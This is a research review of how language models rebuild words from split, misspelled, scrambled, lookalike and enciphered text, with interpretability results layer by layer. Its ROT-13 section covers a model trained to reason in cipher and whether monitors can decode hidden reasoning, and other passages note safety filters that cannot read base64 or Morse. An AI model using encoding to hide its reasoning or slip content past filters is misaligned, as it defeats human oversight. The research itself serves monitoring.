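Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which range from 410 million to about 7 billion parameters. The number of layers the steps took varied with positional encoding, the method by which a model represents token order. Models with learned absolute encoding add a trained vector for each position, so attention has to compute from two such vectors that the tokens are neighbours. Rotary encoding (RoPE) makes attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the score as the distance grows.

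| Positional encoding | Models | Layer at which 80% of the gap closes, two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

Size, training data and tokenizer do not explain the split. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, for example, share a training corpus and a tokenizer, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo reaches it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that direct access to the distance between tokens lets an attention head pick out the preceding fragment in one step. They have not tested this, and comparing twelve existing models gives weaker evidence than training two that differ only in their encoding.

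States in the early layers also predict whether the process will succeed. The researchers averaged the states for the best fifth of splits, subtracted the average for the worst fifth, and used the resulting direction as a probe. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the probe ranked a random successful split above a random failed one 94% of the time. For split words inside Wikipedia sentences, a probe trained on such sentences did so 97% of the time. The test left out the middle three fifths of splits, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Across the twelve models, the figures ranged from 76 to 94% for isolated words and from 86 to 99% for words in sentences.

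Canonicity can be measured only for words that have a single-token form, which rare words and most names lack. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) instead compared the vectors of word pairs with people's ratings of how related the words are. For words that naturally take several tokens, the input embeddings hardly predicted the ratings (rank correlations of 0.15 and 0.06 in two models). By layers 5 and 6, the states at the last piece reached correlations of 0.59 and 0.51, approaching the 0.63 and 0.62 that single-token words have from the start. This suggests that ordinary multi-token words also form early and at the last piece.

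The order of the pieces matters. When the researchers reversed the pieces, the resulting state had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the intact word's state. But *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in most of the six models studied, composed words have the same geometry as sums of their fragments' vectors. Since a sum is the same in any order, addition can describe only part of the process.

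### Text given one character at a time

Splitting text into single characters removes every familiar fragment. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form and measured how many of the usual tokens reappeared in the hidden states. Their recovery score for layer ℓ is

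R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

T is the set of distinct tokens that the text would normally contain. To get P(ℓ), the researchers compared the state at every character with the input embeddings and collected the five best matches from each position. The score is the share of T that appears in this collection. If "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens and only " natural" is missing, the score is 0.8. A token counts even if it appears outside its own letters. Counting only matches within each word's letters gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern across layers.

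To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each word, they took its vector w from the output matrix and subtracted the matching part of the state at each of the word's characters:

h′ = h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here ⟨h, w⟩ is the dot product, so if w has length 1, the new state h′ has no component in the direction of w. The researchers made this change at every layer from a chosen one to the end of the network. Accuracy fell a lot when they started early, but starting late had little effect. They conclude that the models depend on the recovered words in the early layers but no longer do in the later ones. However, starting early also alters more layers, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

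A second experiment blocked attention between characters of the same word and left all other attention in place. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models. In one question about France's capital, blocking attention only within the word "France" cut the probability of "Paris" from over 99.9% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still predicted capital cities, but it no longer singled out France's.

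### Why recovery and accuracy can diverge

If recovered words are what allow a model to understand such text, models that recover more should lose less accuracy. The results of Yang and colleagues on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, don't fit this:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Loss with single characters | Highest recovery score at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points | 96.8% |
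| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 points | 69.9% |

Llama recovers more of the words than Qwen, yet loses about fifteen times as much accuracy.

Timing explains some of this. The table gives each model's best layer, however late it comes. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words appear in the early layers, and most of the rest appear from the middle of the network onwards. Removing words that late barely changes Llama's answers, so the late words raise its score but contribute little to its accuracy. Within a model family, though, models that recover more words early are also more robust. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lose 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively, and the larger ones recover more words early.

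Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B recovers across the layers much as Qwen does but loses 58.4 points. Yang and colleagues tested two possible architectural causes, including whether a model uses the same matrix for input and output, and neither accounted for the differences between model families.

The score may also miss words, because it counts a word only if the state resembles that word's input embedding, and a model could hold the same meaning in another form. Qwen's score falls from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for those with five or more characters. Yet Qwen answers over 93% of the questions correctly, which seems unlikely if it fails to identify most of the longer words in them. It probably represents some of those words in a form that doesn't match their input embeddings. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge a similar limit to canonicity, which would score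 a usable but unusual representation as a partial failure.

### How well models tolerate unusual splits

A model can recognise the words and still fail to give a sensible reply. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% of its normal performance when text was split randomly and 79.4% when it was split into single characters, placing it between Qwen-2.5 and OLMo-2. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, did far worse. Given a request in single characters, they produced garbled text full of odd spellings such as "haviin".

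The base models could still recognise the words. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated oddly split words 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But when they had to tell a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, about the chance level of 50%. Zheng and colleagues infer that both versions treat the unusual pieces as spelling mistakes. A base model continues text in the style of its input, so it goes on making mistakes. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the request is written.

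Their training experiments support this account. A small Llama model learned to handle single characters when its training examples marked where the instruction ended and the response began. Without the markers, only 7% of the words in its output were common English words, compared with 79% in the normal version.

Splitting text in an unusual way can make a model more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy in identifying what a piece of code does was 82.9% when the text was split into single characters, and 68.6% with normal tokens. Its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people group them, instead of from the left.

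The results of Zheng and colleagues come mainly from English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal performance, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B. Longer token sequences explain only part of the loss. With alternative splits at most 5% longer than the normal ones, accuracy on a science test still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English.

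Training on varied splits can reduce the problem, though results differ. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When the model had trained only on normal tokens, random splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. When its training included enough varied splits, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely the test questions were split. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on varied splits of English science questions and tested it in all their languages. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal text, so the relative loss from random splits was still about 8.6%.

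## Misspelled, scrambled and leetspeak words

When a tokenizer splits "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the fragments still spell the word. With a misspelling like "develpoment", the model has to do more than join the fragments to get "development". In Llama-2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues could match misspelled words to the correct word only about half as often as they could match correctly spelled words that had been split into pieces.

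A subword model can't match the letters in "peorsn" to those in "person" the way a human reader can, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. If "person" is a single token, its scrambled form becomes one or more unrelated tokens. The model can connect the two only through what it learned in training, for example from misspellings on the web.

### Scrambled inner letters

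People can often read words whose inner letters are scrambled, as long as the first and last letters stay in place, though psychologists have found that this takes some extra effort. The effect, popularized by an internet meme, is called typoglycemia. *Word Form Matters* (Wang et al., 2025) looks for something similar inside three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

They used 7,556 text samples, each with a target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They varied two quantities:

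scramble ratio = scrambled letters / inner letters

context integrity = context words kept / all context words

Each took the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives a 5 by 5 grid of conditions. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, so at a ratio of 0.5 the researchers shuffled a stretch of five, "onshi", and got "relatinioshp". They replaced each removed context word with an underscore.

They then compared the scrambled word with the original at every layer ℓ, using a measure they call SemRecScore (semantic reconstruction score):

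SemRecScore(ℓ) = cos(x_o, x_s)

Here x_o is the hidden state at the original word's single token, and x_s is the hidden state at the last fragment of the scrambled word. The score is the cosine similarity between these two states, and is similar to the canonicity that Busigin and Pinter measured for correctly spelled words split into fragments.

At the input, the scrambled word's state was unrelated to the original's, even when the scrambling was light. The score then rose through the layers. Wang and colleagues describe recovery at a scrambling ratio of 0.25 as nearly perfect by the final layer, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. They also say that the fully scrambled words lagged by 30%, which would put the lightly scrambled ones at 0.7 or 0.8, so "nearly perfect" seems too strong.

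In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. The researchers suggest that a large model reinterprets such a word as something unrelated instead of forcing it to match the original. A simpler explanation is that late layers mainly prepare the next token, and a model that hasn't clearly identified the current word may predict a different continuation. The score can't distinguish between these explanations.

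Even removing every context word barely changed the curves, apart from a slight drop for lightly scrambled words.

### What a score of 0.5 means

SemRecScore is a raw cosine, so a score of 0.5 might mean that the model has recovered half of a word's meaning or almost none of it, depending on how similar the states of two unrelated words are at the same layer. Park and colleagues' formula adjusts for this baseline. If the cosine between unrelated words averages 0, the adjusted score stays at 0.5, but if it averages 0.4, the score falls to (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

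A good baseline would replace the word with a different one in the same sentence, such as "championship" for "relationship". Both hidden states would then draw on the same preceding words, so the baseline would include any similarity that comes from the context alone. The recovery score that Yang and colleagues used for text split into single characters avoids part of this problem, because it ranks words against each other, and a component that all hidden states share doesn't help the right word outrank the rest.

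Wang and colleagues checked their measure against the models' behaviour. They compared pairs of scramble levels for the same word, testing whether the version with the lower final-layer score also changed the model's predicted continuation more. It did for nearly all pairs as the gap between the two levels approached its maximum. But heavier scrambling could lower the score and change the continuation independently. The check also used only the final layer, whose states the model converts directly into predictions, so it is weak evidence of what a score means in the middle layers.

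The score also depends on a single fragment, the last, although a model could finish working out a word at a later token.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured a smaller change and did include a baseline. The study replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the state at the altered token turned by 43° to 56° on average (a cosine of 0.73 to 0.56). As a baseline, unrelated prompts in the Llama model differed by 34.6° at the end of the user's message. One wrong letter therefore changes the state a great deal, although the baseline probably understates how far apart two unrelated words would be, because every prompt has the same token at that position.

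Unlike Wang and colleagues, David and colleagues saw no consistent improvement with depth. The studies may not conflict, because David and colleagues first measured a quarter of the way through the Llama and Qwen models, and even later in Gemma, so they would have missed any earlier repair. They also measured at the altered token, which isn't necessarily the word's last token.

In all three models, the disturbance shrank quickly over the following words, and in Llama it was below 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. A misspelled word can therefore have an unusual state while the other words in the sentence have nearly normal ones.

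### When the correction takes effect

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) shuffled the inner letters of words in questions and reading passages, then used activation patching to copy a model's internal states from a run on the original text into a run on the altered text. They repeated this with words replaced by others such as "the" and "of". In the early layers of pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters, copying states at the altered words had a larger effect than copying them at the unaltered words. The reverse was true in later layers.

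The early half of this result is close to inevitable, because the unaltered tokens have almost the same states in both runs near the input, so copying them changes little. The later half is more informative because it shows that correcting the misspelled word's state has little effect on the answer once information from it has reached other positions. A repair at the word itself in late layers may therefore come too late to help, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that only early word recovery mattered much for accuracy.

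The same experiments give another reason for caution about cosine similarity. Garg and Beck found that the final token's state in a misspelled prompt often stayed close to its clean counterpart whether or not the model answered correctly. Across all types and amounts of damage, a linear probe on that state after the first layer rated a random failure as more likely to fail than a random success 75 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probe may have done this partly by detecting how badly damaged the prompt was.

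### Typo neurons and typo heads

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that respond to typos. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the matching word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as in "a youneg swan".

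Such a typo also changes how the word splits, so they made a control version with correct letters but the same number of tokens, such as "y" + "oung" to match "you" + "neg". For each neuron n, meaning one of the intermediate values inside an MLP, they computed

Δ(n) = s_typo(n) − max(s_clean(n), s_split(n))

where s is the neuron's average activation on each version, measured at the important word and just before the answer. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.8 on the control. Its score is only 0.1, because it responds mostly to the splitting. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

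In Gemma 2, many typo neurons were in the first fifth of the layers and few were in the last fifth. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three families also had many in the middle layers. When prompts had 16 typos each, more of Gemma 2's typo neurons were in the late layers.

The researchers then set the typo neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from removing as many random neurons:

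| Model | Text | Accuracy, nothing removed | Random neurons removed | Typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | With typo | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With typo | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | With typo | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

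In Gemma 2 2B, removing these neurons lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on text with typos and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text. In both cases, accuracy was 14 points lower than after removing random neurons, so these neurons are not dedicated to typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they handle grammar or word structure more generally. Qwen is a partial exception because, in three of its four sizes, the loss was five points larger with typos than without. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a gap this small needs to be replicated.

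The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the score. It picks out neurons that react to typos, but it doesn't distinguish those that help repair the word from those whose normal function the typo has disrupted.

A similar score for attention heads measures how narrowly or widely each head spreads its attention. The heads that changed most in response to typos spread their attention more widely. Removing the top 1.5% of these heads lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on typos from 0.86 to 0.75, while removing random heads instead lowered it to 0.80. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was 0.67 after removing the typo heads and 0.33 after removing random ones. The evidence for specialised typo heads is therefore weaker than the evidence for typo neurons.

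Wang and colleagues also report attention heads that specialise in word form. They added up the attention from a scrambled word's last token to all of the word's own tokens, and found that heavier scrambling increased this total in every layer. But an intact word is only one token, and heavier scrambling probably splits it into more, so some of the increase may come from adding up more tokens.

### How much context helps

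Three studies, which set quite different tasks, reach different conclusions about context. Wang and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters, while Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use the wider context to correct typos. Sperduti and Moreo found that context alone is almost always enough to identify a scrambled word.

Sperduti and Moreo studied words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They hid one such word in each sentence and checked which candidate BERT, a 2018 model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, assigned the higher probability. It picked the correct word in 96.58% of about 2.6 million sentences. When they also counted words that differ in the order of any of their letters, such as "how" and "who", accuracy was 97.01%.

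BERT never saw a scrambled word in this test, and the rest of the sentence was clean. The result shows that the context contains enough information to choose between a few known candidates, but not that a model uses this information when it reads a misspelling. Some pairs were also hard, with accuracy of 47.5% for "enquire", which has the same inner letters as "Enrique", and 39.1% for "spectre", which competes with "sceptre".

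Context is also rarely needed to identify a scrambled word. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words match another when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Wang and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, and few words that long have such a match. Context therefore had little to add, since "relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship".

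Llama models process text from left to right, which also limits the role of context. Words after the scrambled one cannot affect the model's state at that word's last fragment, so removing them could not change the score. The model may still use them later to compute the meaning of the whole sentence.

Neither point fully explains the result for completely scrambled words. They reached only about 0.5, so the preceding words could have raised that figure much higher, but they didn't raise it. This is reasonable evidence that the Llama models rebuild a word at its last fragment mainly from its letters.

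Tsuji and colleagues instead measured whether the model could name the word that a definition describes. A model could do this without restoring "youneg" to "young" if "swan" and the other clues in the definition were enough. Their claim about the middle layers also rests partly on an earlier theory about what layers at each depth do. They found more typo neurons active at 20 to 40% of Gemma 2's depth when the model answered correctly despite the typo, but they didn't remove context to see whether this pattern changed.

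The findings are compatible if a model relies mainly on letters at the word itself and uses context when those letters fit more than one word. A test would scramble short, ambiguous words such as "form", whose letters also spell "from", in a language model's prompt and vary the words before them.

### Typos remain detectable

A model can recover the intended word and still detect the error. When David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France and gave Paris as the answer. Garg and Beck's probes distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers onwards.

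In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked whether this signal only shows that the model is about to answer wrongly. Written Korean groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. One wrong keystroke can turn a block into a different valid block or leave a stray letter beside it. Typos in a quarter of the syllables lowered accuracy on a Korean exam by up to 10 points.

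Lee and Lee compared two directions in models' hidden states. The first, the typo direction, runs from correctly answered clean questions to misspelled ones. The second runs from correctly to incorrectly answered clean questions. Misspelled questions shifted along the typo direction whether or not the model got them right, so a model can evidently understand a misspelled question without removing every trace of the misspelling. A probe trained on three kinds of typo could also detect a fourth kind that was not in its training data. On average, it ranked a random misspelled question above a random clean one 90.5 to 94.3% of the time, depending on the model.

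### Leetspeak, lookalike letters and inserted symbols

In leetspeak, "4" can stand for "a" because of its shape. Homoglyphs are characters from different scripts that look nearly identical but have different Unicode values, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". Tokens don't record what a character looks like. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) describes a system for finding typed keywords in speech that converts the keywords into images to capture this visual resemblance.

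Software can undo some substitutions before the text reaches a model. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's normalization forms, which convert equivalent characters into a standard version. They can merge an "e" and a separate accent into "é", and some also turn decorative letters into plain ones. They don't convert a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats the two as different letters, so that substitution still reaches the model.

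*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many lookalike characters but not all of them. Gemini, for example, failed to identify one version of the digit 7. This evidence comes only from the models' answers, and there seems to be no published study that follows leetspeak or lookalike letters through a language model layer by layer.

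In the closest work, *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible one, so that "the" became six tokens. Inserting one after each visible character lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 95.6% to 57.5%, and inserting three lowered it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner still reached 70.6% with three.

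Zhuo and colleagues found that the network's internal states for clean and altered inputs had a similarity above 0.6 in most layers, and that some attention heads attended mainly to the real letters. The similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline, because Holmström and colleagues found that random pairs of states in other models averaged well above 0.6 in some layers.

Ignoring inserted symbols leaves a word's letters intact, but ignoring the digits in "h4ck3r" leaves "hckr", so a model also has to know which letters the digits stand for. It may have learned common leetspeak spellings as whole words, since people write them online, but an unusual substitution would need a more general rule. Some of the typos that Tsuji and colleagues studied had inserted digits, as in "s5wan", but those digits didn't stand for letters. None of these results shows at what depth, if at all, "h4ck3r"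 comes to resemble "hacker".

Models can also repair text in their output. Without its extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses when one character was added per letter, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in 5%. When Qwen's cleaned version was accurate, 93% of its answers were correct, compared with 28% when the version contained errors and 33% when there was none. Asking Qwen to remove the added characters first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Once a model has written the problem out, it can work from normally spelled words, even if its internal states for the original text never resembled those for clean text.

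## Base64, letter-substitution ciphers and Morse code

A misspelled word keeps most of its letters and a scrambled word keeps all of them, but a cipher usually replaces every letter. ROT-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "meaning" becomes "zrnavat". No matter how a tokenizer splits "zrnavat", no fragment resembles a part of "meaning". The result can also be misleading, as when "cat" becomes "png", which a model is likely to know as an image format.

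| Code | Rule | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| ROT-13 | Move each letter 13 places | png |
| Caesar cipher | Move each letter a fixed number of places, here 3 | fdw |
| Atbash | Reverse the alphabet, so a becomes z | xzg |
| Morse code | Replace each letter with dots and dashes | -.-. .- - |
| Base64 | Regroup the bits of the text | Y2F0 |

In the first four codes, a letter always has the same replacement. "Meaning" has an "n" in fourth and sixth place, and "zrnavat" has an "a" in both. Base64 doesn't preserve even this pattern. It takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, cuts them into four groups of six bits, and writes each group as one character:

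cat → 01100011 01100001 01110100

regrouped → 011000 110110 000101 110100

as numbers → 24, 54, 5, 52 → Y2F0

A leading space shifts every bit eight places, so the six-bit groups divide the letters differently. " cat" becomes "IGNhdA==", where the equals signs pad the last block. Two leading spaces give "ICBjYXQ=", and three give "ICAgY2F0", which contains "Y2F0" again. The code for "cat" therefore depends on where the word falls in the text, and in two of the three alignments some characters mix bits from "cat" with bits from its neighbours. A model that had only memorised "Y2F0" would miss the word about two times in three.

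### Decoding while reading and decoding by writing

A model could decode encoded text inside the network as it reads, in which case the hidden states at the encoded tokens, or soon after them, would carry the meaning. It could also write out the plain text first, in its reply or its reasoning, and work from that, as Qwen3-30B often did with problems full of inserted characters. The hidden states at the encoded tokens would then not need to carry the meaning.

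Some tests don't let the model write out intermediate steps. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of 16 models, supplies the Atbash rule and the word "HOZBVW", and allows only the decoded word, "SLAYED", as a reply. A correct reply doesn't show that the model decoded the word while reading the prompt. With a longer text, a model can use attention to refer back to the code and convert a few characters each time it writes a token.

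Asking a model to answer an encoded question gives better evidence of understanding than asking it to decode the text. If a model receives "What is the capital of France?" in base64 and immediately writes "Paris", it must have extracted enough of the question to answer it without first writing out the decoded text. The answer alone doesn't show at which layer or token this happened.

### Which codes models can decode

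Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave five models 78 harmless texts in each of nine codes. The texts ranged from news headlines to imitation Shakespeare. These are the shares that each model decoded without a single error in the four easiest codes:

| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 90% | 95% | 1% |
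| GPT-4o | 90% | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 28% | 56% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with a five-character pattern of two symbols. All the models did badly on harder codes. Claude scored 0.12 on the Vigenère cipher, where the shift changes from letter to letter. This score averages exact matches with two measures of partial overlap. It is close to nothing, since Claude scored 0.07 on AES, a modern encryption standard that it had no realistic chance of breaking.

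Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decode only the codes that occur in their training data. GPT-4o's results fit this, since Atbash is as simple a rule as Caesar but probably much rarer online. However, the researchers didn't count how often each code occurs in training data, and rarity isn't the only explanation for the failures, since Bacon's cipher also makes a text almost eight times as long in tokens.

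The prompts included a worked example for each code and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table therefore measures decoding with these aids, and provides little evidence about what happens inside the network as it processes the text.

These models are now old. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 base64 messages and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits or letters. Small models still struggle. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), the base models behind two content filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, recovered almost nothing from base64, Morse, Atbash or ROT-13.

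The most detailed results on decoding without written reasoning come from *Base64Bench*, an October 2025 blog post. It had models encode and decode 1,700 texts of 34 types, from common words to long random keys, without tools or reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. Many errors were small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when the test accepted answers at least 95% similar to the correct one.

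The random strings help to separate memorisation from calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't have seen them in training, yet it perfectly decoded 58% of those about 130 characters long and perfectly encoded 42%. It must therefore have learned something like the conversion rule, at least for short blocks. The smallest models handled some common words but failed on random text, which looks more like memorisation.

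The results show that a network can convert base64 block by block as it writes. Because random keys have no meaning to recover, the results don't show that it also forms the meaning of an encoded sentence while reading it. The post suggests the internal mechanism as a topic for others to research.

### English inside a model that writes ROT-13

The most detailed study of a model's internals while it works in cipher concerns text that the model writes. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, asked whether interpretability tools could reveal a model's reasoning if the written reasoning were unintelligible. None of the open-weight models they tested reasoned legibly in ROT-13 when simply asked to, so they trained one to do it.

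They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an 80-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected its responses to everyday user prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 but left the answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of these examples. The training did not alter the embedding or unembedding matrices, so the output vectors for English words did not change.

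Each of the 50 test questions asked for a state capital but identified the state only through a famous person. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer it, the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly while reasoning in ROT-13.

Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens throughout the encoded reasoning. As the model wrote each ROT-13 word, they measured the probability the lens gave to the word's English translation. This probability was highest around layer 58. At layer 40, the lens returned mostly fragments such as "autiful" and "ahoma", with an occasional "Roosevelt" or "President". At layer 58, after they dropped low-confidence tokens, one transcript included the words "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born".

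They had a small language model rewrite such transcripts as readable paragraphs, a method that doesn't require knowing the code. A larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning and rated those from layer 58 much higher than those from layer 40. The rewriting also introduced errors. In one case, the model being studied had reasoned that Hillary Clinton was secretary of state in 2009. The lens transcript contained "Clinton" but also several instances of "Cond", and the rewritten version named Condoleezza Rice instead. Rice held the office until January 2009, so "Cond" may reflect an alternative answer that the model computed but never wrote.

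A second experiment compared encoded and plain text more directly. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of "Sally Ride" in plain English and subtracted the states for random words. They measured the cosine similarity between the result and the hidden states along the ROT-13 reasoning. Similarity peaked where the encoded text mentioned Ride. The margin over a random control was largest around layer 20 and shrank slowly in later layers.

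The results at layer 20 and layer 58 are consistent, because a state can carry English meaning many layers before it fits the output matrix and the lens returns an English word.

Fang and Marks point out that their training method may have favoured this outcome. The model learned from translations of its own English reasoning, so the easiest solution was probably to keep its middle layers as they were and add a conversion step near the end. A private code that a model developed during reinforcement learning might not map so neatly onto English.

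### The order of steps when a model writes in code

Researchers have found a similar order in models that had no special training in ciphers. Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, asked models to put common English words into ten codes with no written reasoning. In half the prompts, the model saw only a definition and had to find the word first. Out of 30 attempts per code:

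| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Morse | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |

The researchers applied the logit lens to a few prompts that the smaller models had answered correctly. When Llama, which has 32 layers, turned "water" into "w4t3r", the lens showed the English word around layers 22 to 24, shorter pieces such as "wat" and "wa" from layer 28, and the coded characters only in the last two layers. The order was the same in Qwen, where the whole word appeared at layer 32 of 36.

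Gemma's base64 was an exception. The lens showed the first two characters of the code without ever showing the English word. Gemma may have memorised the codes of common words, or it may have represented the English word in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

When the models translated from a code into English, the lens returned the whole English word rather than one letter at a time. This doesn't necessarily show internal reading, because the models were about to write an English word, and Gross and colleagues had chosen words that are single tokens. For Llama, the result can't apply to ROT-13, Morse or base64, because it gave no correct answers in those codes to analyse.

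Reading a code poses a different problem from writing one. To write "meaning" as "zrnavat", a model must already have the English word in some form to choose the right letters, so it is not surprising to find English in the layers before the output. When a user sends "zrnavat", the model starts with unfamiliar fragments and has to convert them early enough for later layers to use the result.

The model that Fang and Marks trained may not have decoded the ROT-13 it wrote, even though each token it wrote became part of its input. When it wrote "Sally Ride" in cipher, its middle-layer states already contained the English name, and at later tokens it could retrieve the name from those states through attention. A cleaner test would give the model ROT-13 text written by someone else.

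### Evidence on encoded text as input

*ALICE* (2025) traces decoding layer by layer in a transformer built to solve cryptograms, puzzles in which each text has its own random letter substitution. The chance that a test puzzle reused a substitution from training was essentially zero, so the network had to work out each one from the text. The researchers trained probes to predict the plain text from each layer and measured how well runs of one to eight letters matched. In later layers, the match changed most for longer runs, which suggests that the network forms whole words late. ROT-13 is a different task for a general language model, because the substitution never changes and the model may have already learned it.

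Sparse autoencoders have found features for encoded text, but the known example identifies only the format. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the MLP of a one-layer model and found a feature for base64. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* reports that one such feature in a dictionary of 512 features split into three more specific ones in a dictionary of 4,096. Later computations can use such a feature to recognize that a string is base64, but it contains no information about the string's meaning.

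Larger models do have features for content. Templeton et al. (2026) extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and found some that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. A similar test for ciphers would check whether a feature for flowers is also active on "sybjre", the ROT-13 form of "flower". There seems to be no published result of this kind.

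In two Llama models, Gross and colleagues averaged the representations of 45 prompts for each of ten codes and 16 natural languages, then compared the averages. The codes clustered together, close to languages that are rare in training data, such as Inupiaq and Amharic. Averaging removes most of each prompt's specific content, so the clusters show that the models represent different kinds of text differently, but don't show whether they understand the text.

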